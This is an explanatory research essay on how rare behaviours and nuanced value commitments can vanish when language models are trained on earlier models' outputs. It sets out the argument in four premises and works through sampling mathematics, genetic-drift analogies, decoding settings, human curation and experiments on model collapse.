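# Loss of rare behaviors when models are trained on earlier models' outputs

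## Why training on model outputs might erase rarely expressed values

Language models learn to produce text from large bodies of existing text. Until a few years ago, people had written nearly all of that text, but developers now train many new models partly, and a few entirely, on text that earlier models wrote. Two bodies of research suggest that rare features disappear when this process repeats. In machine learning, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) reports that when each model in a succession learns from the previous one's outputs, the models first lose the improbable parts of the original data, an effect the paper calls model collapse. In the study of language, experiments on iterated learning, in which a language passes along a chain of learners who each learn from the one before, show that the language becomes simpler and more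 regular.

A model's values might be lost in the same way. Some of the behavior developers most want from a model appears only in unusual situations, so a later model trained on an earlier model's everyday outputs may get very few examples of it.

### What a model learns from text

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of its training, the model gets a stretch of text and has to predict the next token. More exactly, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "the nurse took his blood" it might give "pressure" a probability of 0.9, "sample" 0.03 and "brother" almost nothing. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable, and this goes on for trillions of tokens. Multiplying the predictions together gives the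 probability of a whole passage of $n$ tokens:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A trained model defines a probability distribution over texts, and it writes by sampling from that distribution one token at a time. Training minimizes the average of $-\log P$ over the tokens in the data, where $P$ is the probability the model gives each token. This average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 1 in 10,000 replies to some kind of message takes an unusual turn, the best-fitting model gives that turn a probability of 1 in 10,000.

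The tail of a distribution is the set of outputs or behaviors to which it gives low probability. These are harder to notice than common ones. When the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence built the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), it had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B write programming tasks as training material, and 73% of the tasks ended with "Good luck!", which the team removed. Anyone who reads a handful of that model's original tasks will notice the sign-off, but a reader could go through several thousand and miss something the model does once in 10,000 tasks.

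### How outputs reach later models

The most direct route is distillation, in which a developer trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs, or the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible next token. The usual motive is cost. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) explains that the teacher is large and expensive to run, and a smaller student can come close to it on selected tasks. Outside distillation, "teacher" can also refer to whichever model produces the training data, and "student" to whichever model learns from it.

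Distillation has become an ordinary industrial technique. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and traced its spread from academic experiments into mainstream use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one case from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. They then further trained Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on these examples, so the selected answers were its only exposure to o1.

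Developers also use models to write whole training sets or rewrite existing pages, and this synthetic data now amounts to trillions of tokens. The pre-training data for *K2-Horizon* contained about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, including many worked solutions to mathematics problems generated by GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for the models in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), mostly by rephrasing web text.

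In *It's All Training* (2026), a team from PleIAs and several universities trained models on synthetic text alone. A leading model wrote examples, and the team trained two helper models on them. The helpers then used about 58,000 encyclopedia articles to write most of a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens, and the team trained the final models on that corpus. The final models are therefore two steps removed from the model that wrote the original examples.

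In self-training, a developer samples outputs from a model, scores or sorts them, and trains the same model on the result. The K2 Team did a little of this with two of its smaller models, which tended to fall into repetitive loops. To fix this, the team collected pairs of better and worse continuations from the models' looping outputs and trained the models to prefer the better ones.

The last route is unplanned, since people publish text that models wrote and developers later collect it along with everything else on the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages held AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. They ran software that detects machine-written text on a sample of 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026,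 and corrected for its errors partly with pages from before 2022, when there was little such text. The figure counts pages rather than words and includes text that a person wrote and a model revised, so it doesn't give the share of a training set that comes from models. It does mean that a developer who simply crawls the web will collect a good deal of earlier models' writing.

A generation is one round of this cycle, in which a model is trained on data and then produces data for the next model. Real cycles are more complicated than a chain in which each model teaches only the next. Wu and colleagues point out that a student model's text can be posted on the web and end up in the training data of its former teacher, and that a training set can mix the outputs of several older models with human writing.

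Training on model outputs can pass on behavior as well as facts. *It's All Training* made 20% of its synthetic questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged reply, on the reasoning that a model would learn to answer everything if every question in the corpus came with a confident answer. Values can be passed on the same way, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this deliberately. It publishes a long document, called a constitution, that describes the character it wants Claude to have. Claude uses the constitution to write training data: conversations in which the document might matter, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic can use all of this data to train future versions of Claude.

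### A commitment that seldom shows

A value commitment is a stable tendency to give weight to a particular consideration in the situations where it applies. This definition is about what a model does, so using it doesn't require settling whether a model cares about anything.

Suppose a dozen people at a small firm share a model as an assistant, and it keeps confidences. One mentions that she is pregnant and asks it not to tell her manager. Another admits to looking for a new job. The model helps both and keeps their secrets. Then a third employee confides that he is going to hurt a colleague tonight, and says enough to make the threat credible. The model makes a careful exception by urging him to stop and get help, disclosing only what is needed to protect the colleague, and telling him that it is doing so. If he had only been venting about the colleague, it would have kept quiet.

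Suppose further that a danger of this sort comes up in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, so the exception appears equally rarely. The danger is the triggering situation, meaning a situation in which a given commitment should change what the model does. In the other 9,999 conversations, models with and without the exception could behave identically.

People have long faced the problem in this example. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that when a patient's confidential statements show that someone is at risk, the psychotherapist has a duty to protect that person. A dissenting judge objected that psychiatry depends on patients trusting that the psychiatrist will not tell. Both considerations matter, and a rule that drops either is simpler than the commitment but worse. Companies that run chatbots have faced the same problem. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*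 (2026), the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and it weighs this against users' privacy. Trained staff at OpenAI review the flagged conversations, whereas the model in the example has to handle the matter itself.

The rate of 1 in 10,000 is invented, but it is a reasonable order of magnitude for situations that are rare and matter a great deal when they occur. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 1 in 10,000, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially because such rare events are hard to measure.

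### The argument in four premises

Put together, the worry about values runs as follows.

1. Repeated sampling loses rare behaviors. Each generation learns from a finite sample of the last one's outputs. A behavior that hardly appears in the sample, or fails to appear at all, becomes less likely in the next model, and over enough generations it disappears.
2. Learners fill the gap with something simpler. A student that never saw the careful exception will still meet the triggering situation one day and has to respond somehow. It falls back on a plainer rule, such as "never repeat a confidence" or "report any mention of danger".
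3. Nuanced value commitments behave like other rare items. Whatever happens to an unusual word or an irregular verb as it passes from model to model also happens to the exception about confidences.
4. Nothing in real training restores them. Neither human-written text, nor examples that developers add on purpose, nor any later correction puts the exception back before the next generation learns from this one.

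If all four premises are true, later models keep the common rule and lose the exception. The conclusion depends on all four, and any one of them can be false even if the other three are true.

The exception might survive sampling if every student model learned from thousands of conversations that contained it. Or it might disappear without a simpler rule replacing it. A student could respond erratically to a dangerous secret, telling someone on one occasion and staying silent on the next. That would still be a loss, though of a different kind, and a test for a simpler rule would not find one.

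Model collapse could erase rare words without erasing the model's exception, which may rest on something the model shows all the time, such as concern for people's safety. A student model could learn that concern from ordinary conversations and develop the exception without ever seeing an example of it. Even if values were as fragile as words, a developer who added a thousand good examples of the exception to every new training set would interrupt the loss.

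Each premise needs its own evidence. An experiment in which rare words disappear over ten generations supports the premise about sampling, but it doesn't show whether a disposition to protect third parties behaves like a rare word. The premises can also be partly true. Developers might restore only the exceptions they have thought of, so the outcome for confidences could differ from the outcome for a commitment that nobody wrote down.

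A situation that arises in one conversation out of 10,000 would arise 10,000 times a day in a service that handled 100 million conversations daily. If the successor model never repeated a confidence, the colleague would get no warning. If it reported any mention of danger, it would report people who were only frightened or angry, and others would learn not to confide in it.

Nobody would have chosen either rule. When a company deliberately changes its model's values, people can examine and dispute the decision. Anthropic says it publishes its constitution partly so that readers can tell which of Claude's behaviors the company intended. Under the four premises, such a document could remain unchanged, still describing the careful exception, while the models followed it less and less.

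Conduct in rare situations can change a great deal from one version of a model to the next. In an automated evaluation on more than 1,000 mental health conversations chosen for their difficulty, OpenAI scored an updated GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT, as 92% compliant with the behavior the company wanted, against 27% for the previous version. OpenAI made that improvement deliberately, with help from more than 170 clinicians, and built tests to measure it. The four premises describe an unintended change in the opposite direction.

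## How repeated sampling erases rare behaviors

A student model can lose a behavior even if it learns perfectly, because its training sample may contain no examples of that behavior. The simplest way to study this is to imagine a student that exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training set. Real networks copy less exactly, which can speed up or slow the loss, but the idealized student shows how much of the loss comes from sampling alone.

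### Copying from a finite sample

One example is the assistant that keeps confidences but makes a careful exception when someone is in danger. In this simplified model, each conversation either contains the exception or doesn't, and we ignore the fact that people write half of every real conversation. The teacher makes the exception in a fraction $p$ of its conversations. A developer samples $M$ conversations from the teacher and trains a student on them. If $K$ of them contain the exception, the student will make it at a rate of $K/M$. The next developer then samples $M$ conversations from that student.

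Each sampled conversation contains the exception with probability $p$, independently of the others, so $K$ follows a binomial distribution:

$$K\sim\text{Binomial}(M,p),\qquad \mathbb{E}[K/M]=p,\qquad P(K=0)=(1-p)^M$$

On average, the student shows the rare behavior exactly as often as its teacher did. But if each of the $M$ outputs sampled from the teacher contains the behavior with probability $p$, there is a $(1-p)^M$ chance that none of them do, and the student's rate is then zero. Every sample from that student will also lack the behavior. A rate of zero is therefore an absorbing state, which means no later generation can recover the behavior.

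With $p$ = 1/10,000 and $M$ = 10,000, the developer can expect one exception in the sample, and the chance of getting none is $0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 37%. With 50,000 conversations, the expected number rises to five and the chance of getting none falls to about 0.7%. The researchers in Shanghai who distilled OpenAI's o1 used about 5,000 of its answers. If they had picked those answers at random, a single round of distillation would have had a 61% chance of missing a behavior this rare.

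The risk of losing a rare behavior grows over several generations, because its count can also shrink in stages, from five to two and then to none. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) derives how fast this happens. The formula is easiest to understand as a calculation about family lines, which mathematicians call a branching process.

Each exception in a training set adds $1/M$ to the student's rate, and the student then writes $M$ conversations, so each exception leaves one copy in the next training set on average. The actual number varies. It is zero about 37% of the time, one 37% of the time, two 18% of the time and three or more 8% of the time, which is very nearly a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Let $s_j$ be the probability that the line descending from a single exception still has a member after $j$ more rounds. At the start $s_0=1$.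 A line lasts $j+1$ rounds if at least one of its first copies starts a line that lasts $j$ rounds, and the number of such copies is Poisson with mean $s_j$. Therefore

$$s_{j+1}=1-e^{-s_j}$$

which gives 1, 0.63, 0.47, 0.37 and so on, down to 0.17 after nine rounds. The first sample contains about $Mp$ exceptions, again with Poisson variation, and the behavior disappears only when all of their lines have died out:

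$$P(\text{lost by generation }k)\approx e^{-Mp\,s_{k-1}}$$

For ten generations this comes to 84% with 10,000 conversations per generation, and 42% with 50,000.

| Conversations per generation | Exceptions expected in the first sample | Chance of loss after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 42% | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | practically zero | about 3 in 100 million | 14% |

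All three rows describe the same behavior at the same rate of 1 in 10,000. Whether it survives depends on $Mp$, the number of examples that reach the student, so calling a behavior rare means little without giving the sample size. In the last row, the exception is safe for any number of generations a developer is likely to care about. Its rate still drifts, and after ten generations the count of 100 will typically have moved up or down by about 32.

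### Chance does not favor simple behaviors

The calculation is the same whatever the behavior is. Suppose a model handles dangerous secrets carefully almost every time but reports a harmless remark to the police in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. That crude habit would also have an 84% chance of disappearing within ten generations. Sampling therefore supports the argument's first premise, that rare behaviors get lost, but not its second, that something simpler replaces them.

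Over repeated sampling, chance removes the exception from most lineages (lines of models in which each learns from the one before) and makes it more frequent in the rest, rather than reducing it a little in all of them. After ten generations with 10,000 conversations each, 84% of lineages never make the exception. The average rate across all lineages stays at the original model's 1 in 10,000, so the other 16% must make it at an average rate of about 6 in 10,000.

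If the process runs forever, only one item remains. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove this in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* for a simple model of next-token prediction that trains only on its predecessor's output. They also show that each token's chance of being the only one left equals its original probability. By the same rule, the careful exception would be the only behavior left in 1 lineage out of 10,000, and the assistant in that lineage would treat every conversation as a confession of violent plans.

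Population geneticists have studied this process, which they call genetic drift, for about a century. In their standard model, the Wright-Fisher model, each generation is a random sample of the last and no variant has an advantage. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves that resampling tokens is exactly this model when every generation replaces the whole corpus. If each round redraws only half of the corpus, a token's expected count still doesn't change, and the variance per round is about a quarter smaller. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) had already used the comparison with genetic drift to explain why a rare word that drops out of a corpus doesn't come back. Gilestro (2026) gives an everyday example in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, where rare surnames disappear from small villages even though they have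 no disadvantage.

Gilestro measures diversity as the probability that two items drawn at random are different. Pure drift multiplies this probability by $1-1/M$ each generation. With 10,000 conversations, ten generations reduce it by only 0.1%, yet the exception disappears from 84% of lineages in that time. A developer who tracked only overall diversity would therefore miss the loss.

### The experiments that named model collapse

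Shumailov and colleagues, who introduced the idea of model collapse, traced it to three kinds of error. The main one, statistical approximation error, is the sampling loss just described, and it vanishes as the sample size approaches infinity. Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the data, no matter how much data there is. For example, a single bell curve cannot fit data with two separate peaks. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, for example from a bias in the optimization method or a poorly chosen objective, and would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

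These errors interact in ways that are hard to predict. A more flexible model may fit the true distribution better, or it may fit the noise in its training sample more closely and pass that noise on to the next model.

Shumailov and colleagues also proved a theorem about continuous data. Suppose each generation estimates a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ (the spread) from a fixed number of samples, and then draws the next generation's samples from the Gaussian, or bell curve, with those values. If $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the original distribution, then as the number of generations $k$ goes to infinity

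$$\Sigma_k\to 0\ \text{ with probability 1},\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[W_2^2(\mathcal{N}(\mu_k,\Sigma_k),\mathcal{D}_0)\big]\to\infty$$

where $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. So the spread disappears, and the expected distance from the original grows without limit.

The variance shrinks even though the estimates are unbiased. In one dimension, each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages exactly 1. But a fall of 50% followed by a rise of 50% leaves 75% of the original, and over many generations such products shrink toward zero in every lineage. The average across lineages stays constant only because a few of them still have a very large variance. Those few also drift far from the original mean before they settle, which is why the expected distance keeps growing. The exception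 follows the same pattern, since its average across lineages stays constant while a typical lineage loses it.

For their test on language, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. They first fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and fine-tuned the next generation on the result. They measured the damage with perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average of $-\log P$. A model with a perplexity of 34 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

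Fine-tuning on the real articles had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, their perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. When each new training set included a random 10% of the original articles, the degradation was minor. In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails. Later generations produced more of the text to which the original model assigned high probability, as expected if the tail of the distribution was disappearing. They also produced some text that the original model would never have produced, which means that errors were accumulating too.

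We can't tell from the experiment how much of this came from sampling. Its models generated text by beam search, which favors likely text from the start because it keeps only the five most probable partial continuations at each step. The prompts also kept introducing human-written text. Isolating the effect of sampling would require generating text by ordinary random draws and counting what survives.

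### How fast trained models forget

For a perfect copier, Suresh and colleagues find that the time it takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original data. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, give an approximation that is easier to use. An item with initial probability $p$ has disappeared by generation $t$ with probability

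$$e^{-2Mp/t}$$

For the exception with one expected example, this gives an 82% chance of loss within ten generations, close to the 84% from the family-line calculation. The chance of survival falls to 50% when $t$ is about $2.9\,Mp$, so a behavior with 100 examples in each training set has a 50% chance of lasting about 290 generations.

These rates are less reassuring for language models. Seddik and colleagues point out that a language model learns what to say in a particular context, so the relevant sample is the number of examples of that context. Even a vast corpus may contain few examples of a given context, and collapse within that context could then be quick. However, their model treats contexts as unrelated. Real language models apply what they learn in one context to similar ones, so the effective sample for the exception is probably larger than the number of dangerous secrets in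 the data and smaller than the whole corpus.

Several experiments have compared trained models with the mathematical predictions. Benati and colleagues trained a small neural network on sequences of 30 possible states, then repeatedly retrained it on its own predictions, with 100,000 samples per generation. Across 100 runs, the first state to vanish did so after 311 generations on average, and the spread of extinction times closely matched their formula. This is good evidence that sampling can explain the loss in a small network with a simple task.

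Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, began with trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. The first generation trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*, and each later generation trained only on the previous one's output. Le counted a word as rare if it was outside the 1,000 most frequent. After twelve generations, the training text retained 20% of its rare words for Darwin and 18% for Melville. A drift calculation that used only the word counts, with nothing adjusted to fit the results, predicted the same percentages and was never off by more than about 3 percentage points in any generation. By the end, the Darwin model produced text such as "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept."

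Neural networks lost rare words either faster or more slowly than the calculation predicted. A small network that wrote letter by letter kept only 4% of its rare words after six generations, because it misspelled most of them in the first. Le fine-tuned OPT-125m on Wikipedia text, as Shumailov and colleagues had, but with plain random sampling and no human-written prompts. After ten generations, the lineage still had 59% of its rare words, compared with the 33% expected from drift.

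Every generation in this design started again from OPT-125m's original weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so Le suspected that the pre-trained model was resupplying rare words. To test this, Le used abstracts of computational linguistics papers written after OPT's pre-training and made 30% of every training set human text. Lineages that restarted from the original weights eventually stopped getting worse. Lineages in which each model continued from its predecessor's weights did worse on rare words, and their error was still rising at the end. Compared with models trained only on human text, the restarted lineages had more than twice as much extra error on rare words as on frequent ones, so the models themselves, and not just the text they wrote, had lost rare words first.

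Gilestro describes two kinds of departure from drift, smoothing and sharpening. The sequence-generating networks in that study smoothed, giving some probability to items they had never seen. An item that disappears from the data can therefore return, and these networks lose items more slowly than drift predicts. But they also produce items that never existed in the data, so a count of surviving items overstates how much of the original variety remains. An image-generating network sharpened, concentrating on its most common outputs. Trained only on its own images, it went from thirty distinct types to one within fifteen generations.

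A student that never saw the careful exception might still make it now and then, because smoothing gives some probability to many responses the student has never seen. But smoothing alone would not limit the exception to dangerous secrets.

### A category can outlast its typical members

The examples so far treat each item as either present or absent, but a behavior can also persist in a changed form. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) give an example from images in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*. They used Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of clothing and accessories, to build a mix of T-shirts and bags in which 20% were bags. In each of six rounds, they trained a new image generator on 128 pictures, 72 real and 56 from the previous generator. They also added random noise to the generated pictures' internal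 codes before reusing them.

After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags. Zhang and colleagues then counted only typical bags, those the classifier rated at least as baglike as the median real bag. The share of typical bags had fallen to 57% of its level in the real data.

The two numbers diverged because the noise changed the pictures in two ways. It made some T-shirts odd enough for the classifier to call them bags, which raised the share of bags among the reused pictures by 2.3 percentage points per round. It also made typical bags less typical, and the share of typical bags fell by 3.7 points per round, but the T-shirts classified as bags masked this loss.

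Something similar could happen to the exception about confidences. An evaluator might find that each generation of a model discloses dangerous secrets about equally often, even as later generations take less care in doing so. A later model could stop urging the person to get help, stop telling him before disclosing the secret, and start repeating everything he had said.

This is only an analogy, and the image experiment is fairly limited evidence for it. Bags made up a fifth of the data, so they were hardly rare, and the experiment used only one pair of categories. Much of the loss also came from the added noise, since typical bags kept 82% of their share without it. Still, the loss occurred even though real pictures made up more than half of every training set.

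### Whether replayed random numbers exaggerate collapse

The arithmetic predicts that rare behaviors disappear slowly when samples are large, yet some researchers have reported that models start repeating phrases within a few generations. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that the sampling software is one reason for the mismatch.

A setting called the seed determines which random numbers a program uses to generate text. The program Liu and Han studied, vLLM, chooses each token by drawing a random number for every entry in the vocabulary and picking the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. Over many fresh draws, this picks each token exactly as often as its probability implies. But if a developer sets one seed for a whole batch of requests, vLLM uses the same numbers for all of them. A token that gets a very small number at the twelfth step will then appear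 at the twelfth step of many unrelated texts.

Suppose a token has probability $p$ and its random number is $x$. It wins in a share of requests equal to

$$w_x(p)=e^{-x(1-p)/p}$$

and the average of this share over fresh values of $x$ is $p$, so the errors of different generations tend to cancel, as they do in the binomial model. If the developer also reuses the seed in the next generation, $x$ stays the same. The lucky tokens, which training has just made more probable, are lucky again. What had been random error now pushes in the same direction every time.

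Liu and Han measured diversity as the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique. For StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model, this fraction dropped from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations when every request in every generation used the same seed. It ended at 0.95 when the shared seed changed each generation, and stayed above 0.99 when every request had its own seed. Seven models from five families lost diversity quickly when the seed never changed, and separate seeds for each request prevented the loss in all seven.

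Self-training still did harm without the replay. With separate seeds, five of the eight models in the study drifted slowly, as expected from theory, and the other three became incoherent within three generations. One of those three ended up writing loops of brackets and punctuation, although its diversity score stayed near 1 because no two texts were alike.

It's unclear how many published results this affects. Liu and Han examined one pipeline, which Kazdan and colleagues published in 2025, and found that it sent 64 identical prompts at a time under a single seed. In one round of its released data, three quarters of the entries were texts that appeared 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han didn't estimate how much this changed that study's conclusions or check which other reports of fast collapse used a replayed seed. A replayed seed can't explain the OPT-125m result of Shumailov and colleagues, since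 ordinary beam search makes no random draws.

The objection therefore counts against reports of sudden repetition, which should now describe their seeds. It doesn't affect the binomial calculation, because that calculation assumes fresh draws.

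## How selection for typical outputs speeds the loss

Developers seldom sample a model's outputs neutrally. Their text-generation settings usually favor probable words, and they tend to keep the outputs that people or automatic scorers prefer. This can push the frequency of a rare behavior in the same direction in every generation, whereas chance favors neither direction. Population geneticists call the consistent push selection and the random changes drift. A larger sample does not protect against selection.

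### Settings that favor probable text

A decoding method turns a model's next-token probabilities into text. The most neutral method, plain sampling, follows those probabilities exactly, but *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reports that it produced incoherent text that had little to do with its context. The tail of a model's distribution contains mistakes as well as sensible but rare tokens, and a method that discards tokens based on probability alone removes both.

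One remedy is to lower the temperature, a setting $T$ that changes each probability $p_i$ to

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A sampling temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a lower temperature makes likely tokens even more likely. Nucleus sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* introduced, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold and drops the rest. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the usual threshold between 0.9 and 0.95. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of top tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and beam search looks for the most probable text as a whole.

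Suppose an employee tells a model that he could strangle his boss. The model treats this as venting in 97% of its replies and gently asks whether he means it in the other 3%. If we treat the reply as a single choice between these two options, nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 never produces the question, because the common reply alone exceeds the threshold. Neither do greedy decoding and beam search. A student trained on these replies sees no examples of the question, so one generation of training is enough to lose the behavior.

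A temperature of 0.9 is gentler and reduces the question's share from 3% to 2.1%. But if each student copies its training data perfectly and each developer uses the same setting, the reductions compound. With $o_k$ as the odds of the question in generation $k$,

$$o_k=o_0^{\,1/T^k}$$

which is the same as sampling the first model once at temperature $T^k$. After ten generations that temperature is 0.35, and the question appears in about 1 reply in 21,000. Chance alone would do far less. With 10,000 such replies per generation, the number of questions would start at about 300 and typically move up or down by about 54 in ten generations.

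In real text, a reply spans many tokens, and nucleus sampling can exclude it only at a token that is unlikely given the preceding text. The careful exception is rare only because dangerous secrets are rare. If the model makes the exception 97% of the time when someone reveals one, nucleus sampling would raise that to 100%. Decoding can therefore remove responses that are unusual for their situation, but it can reinforce a rare behavior that is the usual response to a rare situation.

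*The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) found a similar effect on meaning. A sentence that begins "The lawyer understood the contract" could end there or continue with "was void." When the researchers concentrated sampling on the most probable words, the completions leaned further toward the reading the models already favored. The effect appeared in a single round of sampling, without any retraining.

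In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Wikipedia articles and had them continue passages of human text. They then fine-tuned the original models on these continuations, and repeated the process up to generation 9. Greedy decoding and beam search did the most damage, raising GPT-2's perplexity from 29 to about 80 and SmolLM2's from 13 to about 90. Shumailov and colleagues also used beam search, so the damage they found was probably worse than ordinary sampling would have caused. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, conversational systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026.

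A temperature of 0.9 barely changes any single reply, but it was enough to make the text very repetitive. Drayson and colleagues measured diversity by how rarely short sequences of words repeat, and human text scored 89. GPT-2's score fell from 88 to 25, and SmolLM2's fell from 83 to 24.

Plain sampling worked very well for SmolLM2 but badly for GPT-2. SmolLM2's diversity stayed at about 91, and its perplexity rose only from 13.4 to 14.8. GPT-2 also kept its diversity, but by the end its text scored 7 out of 100 for similarity to human writing, and its perplexity was worse than with a lower temperature. Cutting the tail of unlikely words had also removed GPT-2's errors, not just its rarer wordings.

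### When people choose the outputs

Selection can also happen after a model produces its outputs. The image generator Midjourney offers several versions of each picture, and users choose which one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset contains these enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it would learn only from pictures users chose.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a loop built on such choices. In each round, a model produces $K$ candidates, and someone picks candidate $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where the reward $r(x)$ measures how much people like it. The next model trains on the picks.

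In the example about the boss, suppose people compare two replies at a time and prefer the common one to the question in two cases out of three. If $p$ is the question's current share, both candidates are questions with probability $p^2$. One of each comes up with probability $2p(1-p)$, and then the question wins a third of the time. Its share in the next generation is therefore

$$p'=p^2+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 2p(1-p)=\tfrac{2}{3}p+\tfrac{1}{3}p^2$$

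so while it is rare it loses about a third of its share every round. If people prefer the question two times out of three, it gains about a third instead.

| Generation | Temperature of 0.9 | Most people prefer the common reply | Most people prefer the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.84% | 0.92% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 0.28% | 0.41% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.054% | 38% |

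Sampling at a low temperature always makes a rare reply less common, whereas curation can make it more common, depending largely on who chooses the replies. If the rare reply is a question, people who were only venting might find it irritating, while a counselor might prefer it.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that in every round the expected reward rises by an amount proportional to its variance. If $r_*$ is the highest reward any of the first model's outputs can earn, then

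$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_t[e^{r}]+\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Curation keeps favoring higher-scoring outputs as long as scores differ, so the expected reward rises to its maximum and the variance of the reward falls to zero. If the first model gives some probability to outputs with the top reward, the loop converges on those outputs in their original proportions. A rare behavior therefore survives if it ties for the top score but eventually disappears if it scores even slightly lower. The proof assumes that each model learns perfectly from unlimited curated outputs, so chance plays no part in this loss.

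In the limit of many candidates per choice, each round of curation multiplies the probability of an output $x$ by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales. Ferbach and colleagues point out that this links curation to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots. RLHF rewards a model for outputs that people prefer and penalizes it for moving away from its starting point. In this limit, $t$ rounds of curation have the same effect as one round of RLHF with a penalty of weight $1/t$, so more rounds correspond to a weaker penalty and let the model move further from its starting point.

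They also ran the loop on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Each round, they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500. When the reward was an image classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, the generator moved toward making only airplanes over ten rounds.

In a second run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever category it chose. Although the reward didn't favor any category explicitly, the proportions became more and more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some kinds of object than others. A company that selected replies for sounding confident could lose the question about the boss in the same way, even if nobody objected to it.

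### Real data and other models

Mixing in real data stops the decline. If half of each new training set is always human conversations in which the question appears 3% of the time, its share can never fall below 1.5%. In the example where most people prefer the common reply, the share settles at about 2.3%. This helps only if the human data contain the behavior.

Ferbach and colleagues prove the general version, in which the model's distribution stays within a fixed distance of the real data while the expected reward ends up higher than at the start. Their bound requires curated outputs to make up less than $1/K$ of the training set, where $K$ is the number of outputs in each choice, so a choice among four pictures requires less than a quarter. This condition guarantees stability but may be stricter than necessary. In their CIFAR-10 test, training on two parts real data to one part curated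 pictures kept the ten categories roughly equal.

These results describe a model that trains on its own outputs. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two image generators that also train on each other's outputs. They rewarded one for warm colors and the other for cool colors, and trained both until they settled. They then repeated the experiment but gave the warm generator 2,000 extra curated images per round, which raised the curated share of its data from 50% to 60%.

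More curation raised the warm generator's reward when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model. When that share was larger, more curation lowered the reward, because someone had picked many of the curated pictures for being cool.

Feedback between models can reverse the effect of curated data, even when the data favor the right outputs. Zhang and colleagues found this in a simulation of two simple statistical models, where adding curated data to one could lower the other's reward if the two were closely linked.

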